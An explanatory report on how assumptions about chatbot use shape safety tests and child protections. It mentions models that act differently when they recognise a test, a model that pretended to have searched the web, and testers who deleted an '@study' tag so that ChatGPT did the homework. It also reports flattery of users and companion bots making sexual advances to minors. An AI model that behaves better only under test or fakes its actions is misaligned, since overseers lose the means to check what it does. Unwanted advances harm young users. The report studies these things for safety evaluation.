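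Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, points out that the company's new version for teenagers is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan argues that OpenAI therefore knows how to restrict such talk and chooses not to do so for adults. The restriction shows that OpenAI considers such talk unsuitable for teenagers, but not that the company thinks it harms most adults, since many products have stricter rules for children.

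A company's incentives also affect what it bothers to find out, so ignorance and incentive are not really alternative explanations. Flattery makes this worse. Platformer describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. They rated replies more highly when the chatbot endorsed their behaviour, and were more likely to say they would return to it for advice. A company that tracks only ratings and return visits will therefore see success even where some users are being harmed. OpenAI had been tracking return visits since early 2023, and first studied emotional attachment in the autumn of 2024.

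## How use assumptions enter safety evaluations

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed safety tests that mostly covered misuse, and OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance. New tests can miss problems too, because somebody has to decide which kinds of conversation to include and how many of each. Those decisions imply a guess, possibly an unconscious one, about how people use the chatbot.

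### How a test set weights different uses

To estimate how much harm a model will do, a developer needs to know how common each kind of use is, how often the model fails at it, and how serious a failure would be. The expected harm per conversation is

H = Σ pᵤ × fᵤ × sᵤ

Here pᵤ is the share of conversations involving use u, fᵤ is the model's failure rate in those conversations, and sᵤ is the severity of a typical failure. The Σ adds up the results for all uses.

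To use invented rates, suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations about tasks and 10% of emotional ones, and all failures are equally serious. If 5% of the test set is emotional, the developer will report a failure rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. If 20% of real conversations are emotional, the real rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10%, or 2.8%. The reported rate is about half the real one, even though the developer measured the failure rate for each type of conversation correctly.

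A developer that knows the true shares can correct the total without a new test. The developer multiplies each result by the true share of that use divided by its share of the test set. Each emotional conversation then counts 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 times, each task conversation counts about 0.84 times, and the corrected total is 2.8%.

Reweighting can't make up for a small sample, though. A test set of 1,000 conversations would include 50 emotional ones, and five failures out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 4% to 21%. The corrected total could therefore be between 1.7% and 5.1%. Reweighting also assumes that the emotional conversations in the test resemble real ones, which the studies below give reason to doubt.

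Reweighting cannot account for a use that the test set lacks, because there is no failure rate to reweight. If 5% of real conversations are romantic role-play and the test set has none, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.7%, if the model never fails at role-play, to 7.7%, if it always does.

Published safety averages give some topics more weight than others. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) combined 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, or standard test sets, and ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. Their main scores count every conversation equally, so a child-safety benchmark with 130 criteria has six and a half times the weight of a legal one with 20, regardless of how often people ask chatbots about either subject. The researchers also tried giving each benchmark equal weight, which is a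 useful check but doesn't reflect actual use any more closely.

### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety tests consist of single messages, but a person in trouble may mention one sign of it while asking for a recipe and another an hour later while asking for help with a text to a friend.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much this matters in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They wrote a conversation of 21 everyday messages, such as a question about what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them an emergency by itself. One version had all five signs in the last message, while the other had one in every fifth message, starting with the first. Community mental health support workers in London decided what a good final reply would do, from gently suggesting support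 to putting the task aside.

| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers expected almost the same replies in both versions, so by their standard the models' weaker responses weren't justified. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, usually less firmly than the support workers wanted, so its 3% figure doesn't mean that it rarely suggested support.

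Peart and colleagues also scored only the final reply. A model that recommended a doctor at message 11 but answered message 21 without repeating the recommendation got no credit for it. They tested the models through the developer interface, with reasoning switched off and without the standing instructions and safety filters that consumer apps add. The difference between the two versions is therefore better evidence than any single percentage, and none of the percentages is an estimate for the ChatGPT app.

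Both versions were 21 messages long, so the experiment measures the effect of spreading the signs out, not of length. Comparing ordinary short and long tests can't separate the two effects. In *DistressBench* (2026), models scored 0.742 on 299 single-message tasks and 0.685 on 419 longer ones, but the longer tasks may have been harder or had stricter marking criteria. An analysis of whether replies got worse turn by turn was withdrawn because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

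### Adults standing in for teenagers

The best-known comparison of companion products with general-purpose chatbots is *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025). It tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companion products, and excluded pornographic chatbots and those built for mental health. One adult investigator played the teenagers, using standardised prompts to present each chatbot with three crises, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

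General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations (83.3%), and companion products in 10 of 45 (22.2%). The general-purpose chatbots referred the user to a specific source of help in 22 conversations, and the companion products did so in five. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. However, each chatbot had only one conversation per crisis, and all the conversations took place by mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence about how any particular product behaves today.

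Across all 75 conversations, 46.7% of responses were appropriate, but this average gives companion products 60% of the weight. If 95 of every 100 real crises of this kind came up on general-purpose chatbots, an average weighted to match would be about 80%. A parent choosing an app can compare the failure rates of the two product types, but a legislator deciding which products to cover also needs to know what share of crises comes up on each.

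Adults imitating teenagers may also write differently from them. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) reports that synthetic prompts meant to sound like children often reflect how adults write prompts. According to *CAREBench* (2026), one earlier test for children and teenagers took its 200 prompts from collections that adults had written to attack models. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, describes a classifier for detecting sexual risk that was trained on conversations in which adults acted as decoys and performed poorly on real conversations.

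Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated teenagers more realistic in *SAFE-Teen*. Clinicians who treat adolescents wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager respond differently in each copy, for example accepting a chatbot's refusal in one and arguing with it in another.

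When the imaginary teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limit, failure rates rose by about 12 percentage points for diagnosing mental health conditions and for helping with substance misuse, and by about 10 points for advice on medication. When the teenager turned down outside help, failure rates on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. A test that assumes the teenager will accept the chatbot's limits and go to a trusted adult will miss these failures.

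Another version of the test gave the chatbot the user's age range, 13 to 17, and instructions for protecting teenagers. This cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A developer that tests only this way assumes it will know which users are teenagers.

A chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of about nine versions of a scenario, so the headline failure rate of 43.3%, or 24.9% with the instruction, isn't the share of conversations that went wrong. In the comparison of simulated teenagers, failure rates without the instruction were 19.9% for those who accepted help and 23.7% for those who declined it. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no actual teenagers checked them.

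An average over many uses can also hide a problem that mainly affects teenagers. In the ImpactBench conversations, models did better on average with teenagers than with adults, but they gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often with teenagers. The researchers had only 30 conversations per age group for each criterion, so that gap amounts to six conversations and needs to be checked with a larger sample.

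### Ordinary requests that turn risky

A test made up of openly dangerous requests assumes that dangerous conversations begin that way. Chatbots have become better at handling explicit statements such as "I want to end it", according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research. They are less reliable when someone hints at suicidal thoughts.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, ten therapy and companion chatbots all responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". *TherapyProbe* (2026) found the same weakness in three chatbots, which had passed tests with direct statements of crisis but all failed when simulated users disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns.

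The reasoning text that some models produce before they reply may help explain why. Mock and colleagues examined cases in which the teenager had mentioned a warning sign. In the first exchange, the reasoning treated the sign as a safety concern 69% of the time and mentioned it without connecting it to any risk another 30% of the time. After a full disclosure, the share treating it as a safety concern rose to 89%. These models therefore seldom overlooked what the teenager had written, but they often handled it as background to the request. Reasoning text can leave out part of what influences a reply, so this evidence is only suggestive.

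Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026) argue in *The Slow Drift of Support* that developers can easily filter out openly dangerous words, and that the greater danger is a chatbot gradually overstepping its role as it tries to comfort someone in an ordinary conversation. Each message may look harmless on its own, so filters and people writing test prompts can miss the problem.

Testers also need conversations in which nothing is wrong. A chatbot that recommended a crisis line whenever someone mentioned sleeping badly would score very well on a test that included only people in danger, but it would annoy everyone else. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form and counts unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe replies.

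### English and other languages

Most active ChatGPT users write mainly in languages other than English, so an English-only test set does not represent them. To examine how much this matters, government AI institutes from several countries jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and both people and a language model judged the replies.

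Safety was usually slightly worse outside English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. There were exceptions, such as one model that gave acceptable replies on privacy about 14% less often in English than in its best other language. Both models are now old, and most results come from a single run.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a sharper contrast from a smaller test, with no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts (9.3%) across five other languages. If half of all such requests came in those languages, the overall failure rate would be about 4.7%, but an English-only test would have found no failures. However, software labelled the replies, and no native speakers checked the labels. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could also be as high as about 4%.

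Vij and colleagues found that translating an English test set also requires adapting names and other references, since few people would write a Telugu prompt full of English names. Laws also differ, so some Cantonese prompts intended to test malicious use no longer did so when the annotators applied Canadian law.

Translation also makes replies harder to grade. The language model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies. Across languages, the most common source of disagreement was replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The language model often graded these as acceptable.

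The joint test covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, but not emotional support. The Indian users whose chats Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected used other languages more often when expressing themselves than when they wanted a task done. A test set can therefore include ten languages and still leave out the kind of conversation in which people more often switch languages.

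### What companion transcripts show

Scripted tests give every model the same messages, which makes comparisons fair, but a scripted user can't react to what the model says. For example, if a model asks how the person is feeling, the next message could still be a question about dinner.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited about 47,000 turns of conversation between chatbots and people who could reply to them. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of the conversations, and the rest come from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 each week for four weeks. A language model sorted the users' messages into five states, such as distress about oneself, and the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was in each state.

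GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice when people were distressed about themselves, whereas Replika asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because its users talk to many different characters.

When people expressed this kind of distress to GPT-4.1, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The probability of a reply that set a boundary, disagreed or referred the person elsewhere rose by nearly 4 points a week, and very little of that rise was disagreement. A test that sends fixed crisis messages to a fresh chatbot would have shown only the first week's behaviour.

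The researchers see this as gradual disengagement. That may be right, but the chatbot could remember earlier sessions, so it may have had less need to ask by the fourth week. Many safety tests also give credit for referring someone to outside help. Deciding from the transcripts whether the chatbot failed still requires a standard for how it should behave.

The audit doesn't show typical use of companion products. The researchers started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145, after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. That was sensible for a study of how chatbots respond to people's own troubles, but it left out much of what people do on Character.AI. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from an organised study with its own participants, so differences between the three chatbots may partly reflect who was talking to them and why.

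### Tests built from production traffic

A developer can test a new model on real past conversations instead of guessing what people will write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the check on real traffic to see how accurate the predictions were.

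The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It compared the random sample with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The comparison looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. On the kinds that both methods covered, the random sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts, which is close to chance. Prompts chosen for their difficulty are still useful for finding weaknesses, but a change in score on them is poor evidence of what most users will experience.

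For GPT-5.4, the random sample predicted rates only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many of the rates hardly changed. The worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A mismatch between the test system and the real one seems to explain most of that error.

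Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The conventional tests in this comparison were mostly about coding, mathematics and deception, so a test that simulates a teenager in distress might be harder to spot.

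The method reduces users' privacy, even though OpenAI removes identifying details, publishes only totals and excludes people who opted out of training, as it does for its usage statistics. Someone's account of a divorce may become test material for a model that didn't exist when they wrote it. OpenAI also excludes Temporary Chats, which people might well choose for embarrassing subjects, so the test set probably under-represents the most sensitive uses.

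Outsiders can't run the same test, and JCOTS lists the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing among the obstacles to understanding chatbot risks. Outsiders can instead use the public chats in WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that predictions from about 100,000 WildChat conversations were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were far larger for faults involving tools and multi-step tasks, which are rare in chats from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, so WildChat is also a weak source for testing how a model handles a long personal conversation.

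Even a company's own recent traffic contains only past uses. If a new model can remember months of conversation or speak in a warm voice, people may start confiding in it in ways that don't appear in earlier chats. The method also tests one reply at a time, in conversations that an older model helped to shape, so it won't capture how users might respond differently to a more affectionate model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but that check was preliminary and covered the faults they were tracking. It did not examine attachment over weeks.

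### Rare and serious harms

A test that closely matches real use will contain very few conversations about suicide. Developers should still test for such harms however rare they are, as many safety researchers would argue. This is consistent with the formula for expected harm, which includes severity as well as frequency.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose that a model fails on 5% of these messages, and that each failure is 1,000 times as serious as an ordinary one. These failures add 0.0005 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.025 to expected harm, compared with 0.20 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.02 from emotional conversations and 0.008 from tasks in the earlier example. One message in 2,000 would then account for nearly half of the expected harm.

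The result depends heavily on the severity figure. If a failure is only 100 times as serious, the share falls to about 8%. No agreed method exists for deciding how many bad essays are as serious as one reply that encourages a suicide, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single weighted score.

Severity weights also can't help if the test has too few relevant conversations. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A model that fails on 5% of such messages would have a 77% chance of passing all five.

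The solution is a separate test with, say, 1,000 such conversations and its own limit on failures, so that good results elsewhere can't offset bad ones here. To estimate how often the failures will happen in practice, the developer multiplies the failure rate by 0.0005. At July 2025 volumes, a 5% failure rate would mean about 65,000 bad replies a day. Williams and colleagues' method would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, so they similarly suggest deliberately including more high-risk conversations and then correcting the estimates to account for the extra ones.

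A separate test still depends on assumptions about use, because its designers have to decide how the people in it express themselves. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. A test containing only explicit statements would show a failure rate of about 4%. If half of the people at risk only hint at their suicidal thoughts, the true rate would be 26%.

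## How use assumptions shape protections for minors

Like safety tests, protections for minors depend on guesses about how people use chatbots. Most also depend on somebody knowing that the user is a minor. A company's rule against its chatbot flirting with teenagers, for example, won't help a 15-year-old who signed up with a birth year of 1990.

### Minimum ages

A minimum age is the simplest protection. OpenAI sets its minimum at 13, Anthropic at 18, and Character.AI at 13, or 16 in Europe. If a company asks only for a birthdate, children can get past the limit by entering a false one.

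Many younger children use chatbots anyway. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds. By age 13, the figure was nearly three quarters, according to *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026).

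These figures count any use, so they include a 9-year-old who once asked ChatGPT a question with a parent alongside. They don't show how many children under 13 have their own accounts. But a company that assumes younger children are absent has little reason to design anything for them. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 for ages 13 to 17. If its software classifies a 10-year-old only as under 18, that child gets protections meant for teenagers. Younger children may need different protections, since Maheux and colleagues found more role-play among them.

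### How OpenAI predicts age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. OpenAI combines three: a stated birthdate, prediction from behaviour, and a check of a face or document. Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up automatically get extra protections. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

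OpenAI's age prediction model uses signals such as the general topics someone talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that the user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens and emails the user. Adults can leave it by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfies and IDs within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

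This method assumes that minors and adults use ChatGPT differently enough for software to tell them apart. The software may classify a teacher as a minor because they write worksheets for 13-year-olds, or a 16-year-old as an adult because they never ask about homework and talk late at night about a breakup. If personal conversations reveal age less clearly than homework questions do, the software will tend to miss teenagers who confide in ChatGPT.

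An invented example shows what even a fairly accurate model would do. Suppose that 8% of users are minors, and that the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, the results would be:

| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Adults | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged users who really are minors is

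(0.08 × 0.90) / (0.08 × 0.90 + 0.92 × 0.05) = 0.072 / 0.118, or about 61%

The other 39% are adults who must either prove their age or accept the version for teenagers. The model also misses a tenth of the minors. With a billion users, OpenAI would treat 8 million minors as adults and 46 million adults as minors.

OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. If it caught 98% of minors but wrongly flagged 15% of adults, then for every 1,000 users it would miss fewer than 2 minors instead of 8, but flag 138 adults instead of 46. Only 36% of flagged users would be minors.

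### What is known about the errors

In its explanation of age prediction, OpenAI says that the system isn't perfect but gives no error rate. The only public error rate comes from an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* takes its 12% figure from the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

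If the system missed 12% of all 100 million minors, OpenAI would be treating 12 million of them as adults. The true number may be much smaller, because OpenAI doesn't need to predict the age of teenagers who have already given it, and it may have improved the model since. There is no comparable figure for adults mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teenage version and resented having to provide more personal details to leave it, but complaints can't show how common the problem is.

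The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested the system from outside, as Fowler (2026) describes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. The testers registered accounts as adults, then wrote like young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over a week on topics such as starting puberty and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT took this into account in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

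This shows that a child who gives a false birthdate can spend at least a week in the adult version, even after stating their real age. It doesn't give an error rate, because adults wrote the prompts and a week may be too short for a model that relies partly on patterns of use over time.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

A ban on companion products assumes that companion use happens on them. The clearest test case so far is the company Character.AI, which announced on 29 October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change took effect on 25 November. The company had already tried parental controls and stricter content filters.

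Minors can still open Character.AI and use its characters in videos, stories and streams, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The main replacement for chat is Stories, which lets users pick characters and a genre and choose what happens at set points, but a teenager can no longer tell a character about a bad day and get a reply. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates weren't convinced by Stories.

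Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about Character.AI's planned age checks the day after the company announced its age limit. It is also unclear how many minors the company needed to find. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the limit affected about 2 million people, or 10% of 20 million users, but that probably leaves out minors who had registered as adults. On the company's official server on Discord, a group-chat platform, half of the 4,172 people who introduced themselves said they were aged 13 to 17, and a third gave no age. Discord members are probably younger and more enthusiastic than most users, so their ages don't show that half of all users were minors, but the true share could easily be above 10%.

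There seem to be no published figures on where the teenagers went. Some may have given up chatbots, changed their stated age, or moved to another companion product or to ChatGPT. The Aura keyboard records end in September 2025, two months before the ban, so they can't show which they did. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes teenagers on Reddit who were disappointed but thought the company was right. One was angry about the ban but happy that their "addiction might be over finally". These teenagers were still posting in a forum about Character.AI, so they may not be typical of those who left.

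### What teenagers had been doing there

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what minors lost. It covers the Discord community from July 2024 to March 2025. *How do teens really use AI companions?*, an article by the same researchers for general readers, reports an analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. That number appears to combine 2,088 self-introductions with 148 posts about experiences, complaints and requests. The introductions show who the teenagers were and which characters they liked, but the findings on why they used the characters are based mainly on the 148 posts.

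The researchers identified three purposes:

- "Restoration" means seeking comfort or relief. Teenagers turned to favourite fictional characters for reassurance about a maths test or sympathy during a period.
- "Exploration" covers creative writing and testing limits. One teenager developed a plot that ran to three books, while others insulted characters to see how they would answer or played murderers.
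- "Transformation" means working through relationships and identity. A 14-year-old created a trio of "fake friends" who left the user out, and others made copies of themselves.

Of the 2,110 members who said they were under 18, 59% had created at least one character. Many moved between characters as their moods or favourite shows changed. This doesn't fit the usual picture of a lonely teenager with a single artificial friend.

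Posts that mentioned romance were often complaints. Young users described characters that kept making unwanted advances, including a foster father who tried to touch a 16-year-old the user was playing. The Aura researchers couldn't tell whether children or chatbots had started sexual role-play, but these posts suggest that chatbots sometimes did.

The study can't show how common any of these uses were, because it covers enthusiasts who chose to post publicly in channels for complaints and feature requests. Few teenagers would describe a sexual conversation there, and Blake and colleagues acknowledge that privacy or stigma may explain why boyfriend and girlfriend characters hardly appeared. Romantic and sexual role-play were both fairly common in the Aura records, where children weren't writing for an audience.

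### The arguments over the ban

K-12 Dive reported that families had sued Character.AI, alleging that its app led to their children's suicides or suicide attempts. Supporters can also point to how poorly companion products did in the test with simulated teenagers in crisis. Character.AI cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from the relationship with a character, a better filter for sexual or violent language won't prevent it.

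The filters also sometimes failed, as the complaints about unwanted advances show. In a March 2025 poll on the Discord server, about 57% of 4,000 respondents chose 17, the highest age reported, as the youngest suitable age for using the app unsupervised. A company with this evidence could reasonably stop the chats before anyone had proved how often they did harm.

Blake and colleagues argue that the ban stopped valuable uses and did nothing to produce a better chatbot. Teenagers said that role-play had improved their writing and helped them through difficult moments. Character.AI told its young users that it knew most of them used the app creatively and within its rules, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Some of these users may have had few other places to talk. About 15% of the 13- to 17-year-olds on the Discord server mentioned mental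 health in their introductions, and more than a quarter of members of all ages used pronouns that the researchers classed as non-binary.

A ban also can't help teenagers who get past the age check, and it may send others to apps with weaker safeguards. A boy who used to talk about his exams with a chatbot playing a comic-book hero may be safer in a crisis if he switches to ChatGPT, but probably not if he moves to a small app with no filters.

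Neither side has measured the effects. Lawsuits don't show how often harm occurs, and a teenager's belief that role-play helped doesn't prove that it did. The ban is easier to defend as a limit on one product with a worrying record than as a way to end companion use among minors. Most of the children in the Aura study who sought support for sadness or anxiety had done so on ChatGPT, which the ban didn't cover.

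### Parental controls

Developers who offer parental controls assume that a parent knows about the account, but Google, Meta and OpenAI make different assumptions about what that parent needs. The descriptions of Google's and Meta's controls come from JCOTS.

| Company | What a parent can do | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Switch the chatbot on or off for a child under 13 | A parent can approve or reject all uses together |
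| Meta | See broadly what topics a teenager has discussed with AI | The topics will reveal a problem |
| OpenAI | Change settings, block use at certain hours and receive some alerts | The teenager will agree to link accounts and stay linked |

With OpenAI's controls, a parent can switch off voice conversations, image generation or ChatGPT's memory, but can't read the chats. A teenager has to accept the parent's invitation and can unlink the accounts at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* also notes that a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. These limits protect teenagers' privacy, and they mean that the controls work best in families that already trust each other.

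The controls don't apply to a teenager who uses ChatGPT without logging in or has a second account. In Pew's survey, only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots. Parents who know their teenager uses them may still misjudge which settings matter. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, found that 27% of teenagers' posts mentioned emotional support or companionship as a benefit, compared with 5% of posts in parenting forums. People who post on Reddit aren't typical parents or teenagers, but the gap suggests that some parents would switch off image generation and never think about memory, which was one of the features users praised.

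None of the three companies appears to have published how many families use its controls. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts. They wrote that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

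Other evidence suggests low take-up of parental controls. Few British parents had set any rules for AI at home, and 42% of French parents said they felt no support in helping their children use it responsibly, as The News International reported. If 70% of parents knew their child used ChatGPT and a quarter of those linked accounts, the controls would reach about 18% of young users. The quarter is a guess, but OpenAI could publish the actual share without revealing anything about individual families.

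Families that do link accounts can't be sure the controls work as they expect. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier controls with a simulated teenager and found delays in enforcement and exposure to risky content, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. In August 2026 a court in New Mexico ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve chatbots.

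### Alerts about dangerous topics

OpenAI's alerts don't depend on parents reading their teenager's chats. Software looks for messages that suggest serious self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers checks them, and OpenAI contacts the linked parent if the reviewers see signs of acute distress. In August 2026 the company announced it was adding alerts about eating disorders. Since July it has also notified parents if it bans a teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of its parental controls announcement.

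These alerts assume that software can recognise danger from what a conversation is about, which is difficult with violent role-play. OpenAI says its violence alerts aren't meant to apply to fiction, gaming, news or general anger, but the teenagers in the Discord study often wrote fiction in the first person. A message about shooting people in a shop could be a threat or part of a game, and the software may need much of the conversation to tell which.

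Chatbots can also overlook danger. Working with a Stanford laboratory, Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers in crisis for up to an hour. Although they wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, no parent's account received an alert.

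OpenAI told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a family links accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and couldn't have produced an alert. Others had been linked for longer, and the institute stands by its conclusion that a teenager's first disclosure may not reach a parent.

In longer tests, the institute did receive alerts. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 messages from one account, and psychiatrists judged that 541 of them warranted crisis resources. Two alerts came, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, a different account with 251 such messages also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

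The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. That's possible, but two accounts are too few to establish it, and the three-hour delay could explain some of the difference between old and new accounts. Whatever the reason, if a parent receives no alert, that doesn't mean nothing is wrong.

Alerts are also based on the assumption that the parent is safe to tell. One of the imaginary teenagers lived with an abusive father, and the tester playing her wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert could make such a child's situation worse. Other children may stop describing their problems to a chatbot if they learn that a reviewer could read their messages and tell a parent. Their parents would then be less likely to find out, but the chatbot may have been the only place where these children had asked for help.

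### Approval for schoolwork

A school that approves a chatbot for homework assumes pupils will use it to learn. *Children of the Digital Age* describes how a child may start with a homework question and end up talking to the chatbot about a problem with a friend. Any safeguards on a school-managed account don't apply when the pupil uses a personal one. OpenAI offers schools a separate product, ChatGPT for Teachers, and intends ChatGPT for Teens for learning outside the classroom.

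Minors can also use chatbots for schoolwork without learning from it. ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying the answer, and a parent can set Study Hours during which new chats start in that mode. But during these hours ChatGPT only adds "@study" to the start of each message, and when the institute's testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

OpenAI has also added reminders that suggest Study Mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. With Study Mode off, the testers saw a reminder in 91% of their attempts to have an assignment done for them. ChatGPT still did the work in all 80 attempts, compared with about 80% of attempts before the launch. A determined pupil can therefore get an assignment done, but the tests didn't measure how many pupils do this. The reminders may well help pupils who want to understand the work, but schools and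 parents who want to be sure that a pupil did it will need another check, such as asking the pupil to explain it.

### Rules about how a chatbot behaves

Developers can instead restrict a chatbot's behaviour, whatever the topic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the teenage version shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. This version also reminds teenagers to take breaks. Such rules still apply when a chat about chemistry turns personal, and they don't require a parent to link an account.

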